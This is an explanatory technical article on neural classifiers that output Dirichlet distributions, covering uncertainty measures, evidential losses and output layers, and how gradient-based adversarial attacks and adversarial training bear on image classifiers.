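# Neural classifiers with Dirichlet outputs: estimating uncertainty and resisting adversarial inputs

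## Class probabilities, Dirichlet distributions and adversarial inputs

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a single list of probabilities, one per class. Since 2018 several research groups have built classifiers that output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. These classifiers are meant to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The classes may overlap, so that nobody could name the right one with confidence, or the training data may have contained too little that resembles the input. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) claimed that their classifier also had "endurance against adversarial perturbations", which are small changes that someone makes to an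 input to cause an error.

### What a softmax output leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that computes one real number zₖ, a score or "logit", for each of K classes. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores affect the result. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, averaged over the training examples.

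This procedure yields a single estimate of the class probabilities and, as Sensoy and colleagues point out, no measure of how far off that estimate might be. They rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps and ran each version through LeNet, a small image classifier. LeNet classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees of rotation and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers.

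An evenly split softmax output is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either chance or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might answer 50/50 in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, but no amount of study will improve on 50/50 for a fair coin.

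Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt about the label that would remain even if the true class probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the class probabilities themselves, which more data could reduce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the resemblance between the digits 0 and 6 as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. A picture of an object that appeared in no training image is a source of epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is useful mainly to someone who can decline to answer or collect more data instead of choosing a class immediately.

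The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that two overlapping classes may become separable when each input includes an extra measurement, so uncertainty is "irreducible" only for a given description of the inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs the opposite case, in which more data from the deployment distribution never reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two quantities. The distinction is still usable as long as "more data" means data of a relevant kind.

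Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one of a kind absent from the training distribution. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a cat picture shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the ten digits, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, treat uncertainty about such inputs as a separate, "distributional" kind and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Most of the later literature on Dirichlet classifiers treats both kinds as epistemic.

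### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

A list of K class probabilities that sum to one is a point in a geometric figure called the simplex. With two classes, the simplex is a line segment. With three, it is a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one class and the centre represents equal probabilities. A softmax classifier outputs one point for each input, and expressing uncertainty about that point requires a distribution over the simplex.

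Older methods estimate the spread of class probabilities by running the same input several times. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each run uses a different set of weights drawn from it. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each of many passes. A deep ensemble runs the input through several separately trained networks. Each pass produces a point on the simplex, and the points should cluster for familiar inputs and scatter for unfamiliar ones. These methods need several passes per prediction, whereas a Dirichlet classifier computes a whole distribution over the simplex in one.

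That shape has the density

Dir(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) · Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

for points p on the simplex. The K positive numbers αₖ are the concentration parameters, and B(α), the multinomial beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability one. Their sum S is the strength, which some papers write α₀ and call the precision. Dividing each αₖ by S gives the predictive mean, the average class probabilities under the Dirichlet, and the classifier picks the class for which this is largest. If m is the predictive mean for one class, the variance of that class's probability is m(1 − m)/(S + 1), so a larger S means a narrower distribution around the same mean. Three examples with three classes show what the extra number adds.

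| Concentration parameters | S | Predictive mean | Standard deviation of p₁ | Shape on the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | narrow peak near a corner |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.027 | narrow peak at the centre |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.24 | flat |

Malinin and Gales want a network to produce the corner peak for a clear example of a class, the central peak where classes overlap, and the flat distribution for an OOD input. The central peak and the flat distribution differ only in strength. They have the same predictive mean, so a softmax classifier would give the same output for both.

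The Dirichlet parameters can be read as counts. If an observer starts with the flat Dirichlet, whose parameters all equal one, and then records nₖ outcomes of each class k, the updated belief is a Dirichlet with αₖ = nₖ + 1 (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018, *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*). Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example about a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may guess 20% from scant data. Records of 499 wet and 499 dry days under similar conditions would give parameters of 500 and 500, so the chance of rain would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.016. Records of no wet days and three dry ones would give parameters of 1 and 4, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation ten times as large.

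Nobody has such counts for a photograph, so a Dirichlet classifier has to output numbers that behave as if someone had counted similar training images. "Evidential" models therefore call αₖ − 1 the evidence for class k. Interpreting the parameters as counts is provably correct for the forecaster's records, but for a trained network, experiments have to confirm it.

### Adversarial inputs and how attackers find them

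*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial input. If a classifier assigns an input x to its correct class, a second input z is adversarial when the classifier assigns z to a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid input (for images, every pixel value is between 0 and 1).

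Two distances are commonly used to measure changes to an image. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Under the L-infinity limit, all 3,072 colour values in an image can change at once, each by about 3% of its range. Under the L2 limit, one value can change by half its range if the others stay fixed, or all of them can change by slightly under 1%.

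Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

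Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss: z = x + ε · sign(∇L). With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence was 97.6%, so the softmax probabilities did not indicate that its predictions were unreliable.

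Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted point if it is outside the limit, and recomputes the gradient. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points inside the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that such runs ended at similar loss values even when they started far apart. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

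Croce and Hein showed that PGD can overstate a network's robustness when its step size is poor, or when the network is so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. They developed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings that don't need tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for a nearby class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial inputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

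The standard forms of FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are label attacks, which are designed to change the predicted class without regard to any uncertainty the classifier reports. An attacker who knows about that uncertainty can target it as well.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

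where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the input. The inner part is an attack, in practice PGD, which looks for the most damaging permitted change to each training image. The outer part is ordinary training on the images that result. Because the weights keep changing, the trainer must rerun the attack throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a cheaper version that mixed clean and FGSM losses in equal parts. It cut their network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

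Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the models in RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The most robust model at the 8/255 limit correctly classified 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered ones. Bunzel could match 96 of the adversarially trained models at that limit with an undefended network of the same or a related design. On unaltered images, these models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than their undefended counterparts. A method that used Dirichlet outputs to resist attacks as well as to estimate uncertainty, without this loss of accuracy, would therefore be valuable.

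### Why high uncertainty might expose an attack

The case for expecting such a defence is short:

1. Adversarial inputs are unlike the training data.
2. A Dirichlet classifier has little evidence for inputs unlike its training data.
3. So it should report high uncertainty on adversarial inputs.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) state the expectation in nearly these words in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, then test it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave earlier support for the opening premise when they described adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the premise about evidence with a plot of two classes. A test point midway between many examples of each class should get an even split with low uncertainty, while a point far from all the examples should get small beliefs and high uncertainty. *Generalized Regularized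 Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) repeats the expectation that evidential models give high uncertainty on unseen kinds of input.

The argument's weak spot is that the word "unlike" can change its meaning between the premises. An adversarial image is improbable as a photograph, but its pixel values are very close to those of an ordinary one. Evidence depends on a third measure, which Kaplan and colleagues say has to be distance in some space of features, probably not the raw pixels. A network learns its own features, and an attacker who can manipulate them might move an image of a frog close to the training examples of deer, where evidence is plentiful. The image would then be unlike a natural photograph but similar in its features to the training examples, so the conclusion would not follow.

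Even if the argument is sound, the classifier would only give a warning. Kopetzki and colleagues hold that when a change to an input is too small to matter to a person, the classifier should ideally predict the correct class rather than abstain. Whether a warning is good enough depends on what happens to the inputs that the classifier declines to classify.

Different stages of building a Dirichlet classifier test different parts of the argument. The choice of output layer and uncertainty measure determines what "high uncertainty" means in the conclusion. Training on class labels alone includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it tests whether evidence decreases away from the training data when the network hasn't been trained to make it do so. Training on outliers with a flat Dirichlet as the target tests whether a network can learn this behaviour from examples and generalise to other kinds of outlier.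 Checking whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows tests whether evidence reflects the data at all.

Attacks test the conclusion that the classifier will give high uncertainty on adversarial inputs, and comparing them with ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs helps to locate a fault in the argument. If a digit classifier gave high uncertainty on letters but low uncertainty on altered digits, this would cast doubt on the claim that adversarial inputs differ from the training data in ways that matter to the network. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which changes the predicted class while keeping uncertainty low. Comparing predictions across altered copies of one input tests a weaker form of the opening premise, namely that an attack leaves some detectable trace, whether or not the evidence for any single copy is low.

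## Setting up the output layer and reading its uncertainty

An ordinary classifier can be turned into a Dirichlet classifier by replacing the softmax with a different function. The last layer still computes one score zₖ per class, and the new function turns these scores into concentration parameters αₖ. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, note that the rest of the architecture needs no major modification. The choice of function determines which Dirichlet distributions the network can output and how well it learns.

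### From scores to concentration parameters

Evidential models compute a non-negative evidence eₖ for each class and set αₖ = eₖ + 1. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, eₖ = max(0, zₖ), which replaces negative scores with zero. Later models often use softplus, eₖ = ln(1 + exp(zₖ)), a smooth version of ReLU, or the exponential, eₖ = exp(zₖ). Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, can set αₖ = exp(zₖ) without adding one.

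For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the four options give these results:

| Output layer | Concentration parameters | S | Predictive mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU evidence + 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) |
| Softplus evidence + 1 | (3.13, 2.31, 1.69) | 7.1 | (0.44, 0.32, 0.24) |
| Exponential evidence + 1 | (8.39, 3.72, 2) | 14.1 | (0.59, 0.26, 0.14) |
| αₖ = exp(zₖ) | (7.39, 2.72, 1) | 11.1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |

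The last row has the same class probabilities as an ordinary softmax, because dividing exp(zₖ) by the sum of the exponentials is the softmax formula. Malinin and Gales conclude that one can view any softmax classifier as predicting the mean of a Dirichlet. The strength S of that Dirichlet is arbitrary, because cross-entropy training depends only on the mean. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same mean as 2, 1 and 0, but a strength of about 245,000 instead of 11. S becomes informative only if the training loss also depends on it.

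Adding one keeps every αₖ at or above one, which makes the flat Dirichlet the least informative output available. It also means that raising all the scores together changes the predictive mean as well as the strength. With αₖ = exp(zₖ), the parameters can fall below one, and the Dirichlet then concentrates its probability at the corners and edges of the simplex, which causes problems for some of the uncertainty measures below.

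### Belief masses and vacuity

The added one comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with opinions that leave room for ignorance. Subjective logic builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows a reasoner to assign belief to a whole set of possible answers without dividing it among them. Belief assigned to the set of all K classes amounts to "I do not know". An opinion consists of a belief mass bₖ for each class and an uncertainty mass u, now usually called vacuity:

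bₖ = eₖ / S  and  u = K / S, so that u + Σₖ bₖ = 1

Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. With no evidence, all belief masses are zero, u is 1 and the Dirichlet is flat. Suppose that after some training the opinion about an image has a belief mass of 0.8 for the first class and zero for the others. The remaining 0.2 is the vacuity u, so S = 10 / 0.2 = 50. The evidence for the first class is 50 × 0.8 = 40, which gives the parameters (41, 1, …, 1).

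The predictive mean for the first class is 41/50, or 0.82, slightly more than its belief mass. The difference is the class's share of the vacuity, which subjective logic divides among the classes according to a "base rate", the probability each class has before any evidence. With equal base rates, each of the ten classes receives 0.02.

The general formula is αₖ = eₖ + aₖW, where aₖ is the base rate and W is a "prior weight" that sets how much evidence it takes to move the opinion away from the base rates. Evidential models usually set W = K and all base rates to 1/K, which gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. Gao and colleagues stress that subjective logic does not require this choice. They describe a variant called Relaxed-EDL, which treats W as adjustable.

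A vacuity value is meaningful only in relation to the number of classes, K, and the prior weight, W. With 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes, vacuity is 0.2 if W is 10 but 0.02 if W is 1. With 1,000 classes and W = K, the same evidence would leave vacuity at 0.96 and give the favoured class a probability of only 0.04. Raising that probability to one half would take almost 1,000 units of evidence.

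### When all the evidence is zero

Zero evidence for every class is the output that a builder wants for an unfamiliar input. During training, though, it can stop the network from learning. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss L, and the chain rule splits the gradient for each score into two factors:

∂L/∂zₖ = ∂L/∂αₖ · ∂eₖ/∂zₖ

For ReLU evidence, the second factor is 1 when zₖ is positive and 0 when it is negative. If a training image has a negative score for every class, all the evidence is zero and so are all K gradients. The image then has no effect on the weights, whichever loss the builder uses, unless updates from other images later push one of its scores above zero.

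Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, demonstrated the problem by training LeNet on only four images of handwritten digits, without dropout and with ReLU evidence and a squared-error loss. Accuracy rose to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there because the network had assigned zero evidence to the other two images. An ordinary softmax network fitted all four images.

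The usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes doesn't solve this problem, because it lowers that evidence without raising the evidence for the correct class. It can therefore push more images towards zero evidence.

The slopes of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)), and the exponential, exp(zₖ), never reach exactly zero, but both shrink towards it as the score zₖ falls. The table shows the size of this effect for three classes and the loss ln S − ln αᵧ, where y is the correct class. Sensoy and colleagues considered this loss and two others. Training raises the score when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

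| Output layer | Correct class, all scores −5 | Correct class, all scores 0 | Wrong class with score 10, others 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU evidence + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Softplus evidence + 1 | −0.004 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Exponential evidence + 1 | −0.004 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| αₖ = exp(zₖ) | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 |

Pandey and Yu proved that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus when all scores are negative. But the exponential's slope is only 1 + exp(zₖ) times that of softplus, which makes almost no difference at a score of −5. The exponential helps more when scores are near zero, and most when the network has strong evidence for a wrong class. With ReLU or softplus, the gradient that should remove wrong evidence is at most 1/S, so it shrinks as that evidence grows. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* notes that this gradient cannot exceed 1/K, which is 0.01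 for 100 classes.

The bottom row of the table shows that adding 1 to the evidence causes the weak gradient at low scores. With αₖ = exp(zₖ), this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, and its gradient depends only on the differences between the scores. With the 1 added, tiny amounts of evidence barely change αₖ, so they have little effect on the loss.

Pandey and Yu compared the three evidence functions using this loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy was 61.3% with ReLU, 74.5% with softplus and 76.1% with the exponential. On CIFAR-10, softplus and the exponential both reached about 95%, while ReLU averaged 41.4% and varied by about 20 points between runs. On MNIST, all three exceeded 98%. According to Gao and colleagues, most recent evidential models use softplus or the exponential.

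Results depend on more than the evidence function. With the squared-error loss, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 31.5% for ReLU, 15.7% for softplus and 43.0% for the exponential. Even with the exponential, training images can end up with almost no evidence. Pandey and Yu trained CIFAR-100 models with a strong penalty on wrong evidence and counted the training images with an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class. The count was all 50,000 with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus and 48,318 with the exponential. The exponential model would therefore give a vacuity of at least 0.99 for about 97% of its training images, so high vacuity doesn't always mean that the network has seen nothing similar.

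To fix this, Pandey and Yu added the term −u · ln(eᵧ) to the loss, using exponential evidence and treating u as a constant. The term's gradient with respect to the correct class's score is −u, which is strongest when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence grows. Only 30 training images then remained at or below 0.01, and CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly to 76.4%. With the squared-error loss, accuracy rose much more, from 43.0% to 75.7%.

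*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* extends the remedy to other evidence functions by applying it directly to the score. It also introduces an evidence function that equals exp(z) for negative scores and z + 1 for positive ones. This function keeps the larger slope of the exponential near zero, but grows only linearly at high scores.

The evidence function also affects how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Pandey and Yu measured how often a random photograph of a house number had higher vacuity than a random CIFAR-100 test image. The rate was 74% for ReLU, 81% for softplus and 88% for the exponential. An ordinary softmax network, using its highest class probability as the confidence score, reached 87%, which is better than the Dirichlet outputs with ReLU or softplus.

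### Formulas for the uncertainty measures

The uncertainty measures can all be calculated from the network's outputs αₖ. Most of them use entropy, which for a list of probabilities p is −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. For a Dirichlet, one can either average the class probabilities and then take the entropy, or take the entropy of each possible list of probabilities and then average. The difference between the two results is the mutual information.

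| Measure | Formula, with mₖ = αₖ/S | What researchers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean | mₖ | choosing the class |
| Predictive entropy | −Σₖ mₖ ln mₖ | total uncertainty |
| Expected entropy | ψ(S + 1) − Σₖ mₖ ψ(αₖ + 1) | aleatoric uncertainty |
| Mutual information | predictive entropy − expected entropy | epistemic uncertainty |
| Differential entropy | ln B(α) + (S − K) ψ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ψ(αₖ) | epistemic uncertainty |
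| Vacuity | K / S | epistemic uncertainty |

Here ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the log-gamma function), which most numerical libraries include. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) derives the closed form for mutual information. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) point out that a Dirichlet gives the same uncertainty measures as an ensemble, but without sampling.

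Expected entropy is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the true class probabilities. Mutual information is how much knowing those probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet and their mean.

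Differential entropy measures how spread out a Dirichlet is over the simplex. It can be negative because densities can exceed 1. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) identifies the flat Dirichlet as the one with the highest differential entropy. Any other Dirichlet's differential entropy is lower by exactly its KL divergence from the flat one, the same quantity Sensoy and colleagues used to penalise wrong evidence.

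### Three worked cases

Three Dirichlet distributions show how the measures behave: the corner peak for a clear example, with parameters (28, 1, 1); the central peak for overlapping classes, with (10, 10, 10); and the flat Dirichlet for an unfamiliar input, with (1, 1, 1). Entropies are calculated with natural logarithms.

| Measure | (28, 1, 1) | (10, 10, 10) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.291 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
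| Expected entropy | 0.263 | 1.066 | 0.833 |
| Mutual information | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −4.80 | −2.27 | −0.69 |
| Vacuity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

When the parameters are whole numbers, the expected entropy can be checked by hand, because its digamma terms reduce to sums of the form Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The expected entropy is then H_S minus the average of H_αₖ, weighted by the predictive mean. For (1, 1, 1), this is H₃ − H₁ = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. For (10, 10, 10), it is H₃₀ − H₁₀ = 3.995 − 2.929 = 1.066.

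Predictive entropy is 1.099, or ln 3, for both (10, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1). It depends only on the predictive mean, so it can't distinguish a familiar but ambiguous input from one for which the network has no evidence. Mutual information is eight times as high for (1, 1, 1) as for (10, 10, 10), and vacuity is ten times as high.

The flat Dirichlet, (1, 1, 1), has lower expected entropy than (10, 10, 10) because it treats every list of class probabilities as equally plausible, including very uneven ones, which have lower entropy. The (10, 10, 10) Dirichlet puts nearly all its probability close to an even split. In a random draw, the largest of the three class probabilities averages 0.61 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.42 for (10, 10, 10).

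This limits how far expected entropy can be interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. For a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 1), the decomposition assigns 0.833 of the total 1.099 to aleatoric uncertainty, even though the parameters reflect no evidence about how noisy the classes are. The mismatch grows with the number of classes. For a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, mutual information is only 0.42 out of a total of 6.91, so the decomposition classifies 94% of the uncertainty as aleatoric despite a complete lack of evidence. Mutual information is more useful for comparing inputs to the same classifier than as a share of the total.

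Ulmer and colleagues obtained similar shapes from a network trained on petal measurements from the Iris dataset, which covers three species of flower. They compared this Dirichlet classifier with an ensemble of 50 networks and with 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet lay between those two species. For a point far from all the data, it was almost flat, while the ensemble and dropout predictions still leaned towards two of the species. These few points, from a problem with two plotted measurements, illustrate what the output can look like but are little evidence of how reliably larger networks produce it.

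Dissonance is another measure for evidential models that separates (10, 10, 10) from (1, 1, 1). Gao and colleagues describe it as uncertainty from conflicting evidence, and it is high when several classes have large and similar belief masses. The belief masses for (10, 10, 10) are 0.3 each, which gives a dissonance of 0.9. Dissonance is zero for (28, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) because neither has more than one class with a nonzero belief mass. Gao and colleagues warn that dissonance doesn't correspond exactly to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

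### Disputes over the measures

All three epistemic measures are highest for (1, 1, 1), but they differ in how they compare the other two cases. Vacuity is the same for (28, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) because it depends only on S and K. Mutual information is almost the same for both. When all the parameters are large, it is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), so it adds little to vacuity. Differential entropy is much higher for (10, 10, 10) because a Dirichlet with the same strength spreads out more at the centre of the simplex than near a corner.

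In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) build on Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the entropy-based measures and list criteria that a good measure should satisfy. One is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a distribution moves across the simplex without changing its spread.

Mutual information fails this test. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of the first is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The mutual information is then 0.020. If the two possible values are 0.8 and 1.0 instead, the gap between them is the same, but the mutual information is 0.075, nearly four times as high.

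Sale and colleagues also report that the entropy-based measures fail a second criterion, that epistemic uncertainty should rise when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. This seems too harsh on mutual information. Because entropy is concave, spreading the distribution out lowers the expected entropy and leaves the predictive entropy unchanged, so mutual information rises as the criterion requires. Predictive entropy does fail the criterion, but it measures total rather than epistemic uncertainty.

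Their alternative measures how far one would have to move a distribution's probability to remove each kind of uncertainty. The measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it travels. For a Dirichlet, the definitions simplify as follows:

- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest predictive mean.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average, over draws from the Dirichlet, of the largest class probability in each draw.
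- Epistemic uncertainty is half the average of Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| over draws p, where q is the single point on the simplex that makes this average smallest.

Applied to the three worked cases, they give:

| Distance-based measure | (28, 1, 1) | (10, 10, 10) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Aleatoric | 0.067 | 0.576 | 0.389 |
| Epistemic | 0.040 | 0.102 | 0.296 |

Under the new measures, as under the entropy-based ones, total uncertainty is the same for (10, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1), and the flat Dirichlet has the lower aleatoric uncertainty. The main difference is that epistemic uncertainty is now two and a half times as high for (10, 10, 10) as for (28, 1, 1), in line with its wider spread. The aleatoric and epistemic values no longer add up to the total. The new measures also take more computation, since the aleatoric one requires random draws from the Dirichlet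 and the epistemic one requires a small optimisation. Neither needs another pass through the network.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose measuring epistemic uncertainty as the average KL divergence between two independent draws. Sale and colleagues object that this measure has no upper limit. For a Dirichlet, the digamma terms cancel and the measure equals (K − 1)/S, which is vacuity multiplied by (K − 1)/K. It therefore ranks inputs to a given classifier exactly as vacuity does. It also has an upper limit whenever the output layer adds one to the evidence.

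Researchers also disagree about which distribution represents the greatest epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues choose the flat distribution, while Sale and colleagues choose one that divides all its weight equally among the corners of the simplex. This second distribution represents someone who is sure that the label involves no chance but has no idea which class is right. A Dirichlet approaches it as its parameters fall towards zero.

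This dispute matters in practice only if the output layer can produce parameters below one. Evidential models can't, but a network with αₖ = exp(zₖ) can. For the parameters (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), mutual information is 0.84, three times its value for the flat Dirichlet, while differential entropy is −13.0, far lower than for the confident prediction (28, 1, 1). A threshold on mutual information could therefore reject this input as uncertain while a threshold on differential entropy accepted it as certain. K/S is 10, which is too large to be a share of an opinion.

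These arguments are about which properties a measure should have, and Sale and colleagues left a systematic experimental comparison on evidential networks to future work. For a classifier that adds one to its evidence, the choice of measure mostly affects familiar inputs whose classes overlap. A threshold on differential entropy may reject some of these inputs while accepting clear examples with the same Dirichlet strength, whereas a threshold on vacuity accepts or rejects both.

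## Training from class labels alone

A training label gives the correct class of an image but not how much evidence the network should have for that class. Training therefore needs a loss that scores a Dirichlet distribution against a single label. Sensoy and colleagues proposed three such losses, and most later evidential methods adapt one of them.

### Three ways to score a Dirichlet

Suppose we draw a list of class probabilities p from the predicted Dirichlet. If y is the correct class, this draw gives the label a probability of pᵧ. Averaged over all draws, pᵧ is the predictive mean αᵧ/S. Minus the logarithm of that average is the log marginal likelihood loss, or log loss for short:

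L_log = −ln(αᵧ/S) = ln S − ln αᵧ

Expected cross-entropy takes the logarithm of each draw first and averages afterwards. The average of ln pᵧ equals the derivative of ln B(α) with respect to αᵧ, where B(α) is the constant in the Dirichlet density. Because ln B(α) = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S), and the digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, the loss is

L_CE = ψ(S) − ψ(αᵧ)

Expected squared error compares each draw with a list t that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average squared distance between a random number and a fixed target is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance. With mₖ = αₖ/S, this gives

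L_sq = Σₖ (tₖ − mₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(S + 1)

The same recipe works for any loss on an ordinary list of probabilities, and *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) states it in that general form.

The earlier ten-class opinion has parameters (41, 1, …, 1), so S is 50 and the predictive means are 0.82 for the first class, which we assume is correct, and 0.02 for each of the others.

- Error: 0.18² + 9 × 0.02² = 0.0324 + 0.0036 = 0.036
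- Variance: (0.82 × 0.18 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.98) / 51 = 0.0064
- Expected squared error: 0.036 + 0.0064 = 0.042

The table compares this opinion with three others, again with the first class correct.

| Concentration parameters | Log loss | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, …, 1) | 2.30 | 2.83 | 0.98 |
| (41, 1, …, 1) | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| (401, 1, …, 1) | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.0006 |
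| (1, 41, 1, …, 1) | 3.91 | 4.48 | 1.64 |

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared-error loss. They proved that, for each class, the variance part of this loss is smaller than the error part when every Dirichlet parameter is at least one, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. They also proved that the error part falls when the correct class gains evidence or when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some.

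They rejected the log loss and expected cross-entropy because, in their experiments, both produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. They left the explanation to future work, but the table suggests one. Raising the correct evidence from 40 to 400 lowers either logarithmic loss by about 0.18 and the squared-error loss by only 0.04. At high strength S, the logarithmic losses shrink in proportion to 1/S and the squared-error loss in proportion to 1/S². The logarithmic losses therefore keep pushing evidence upwards long after the network has classified an image correctly.

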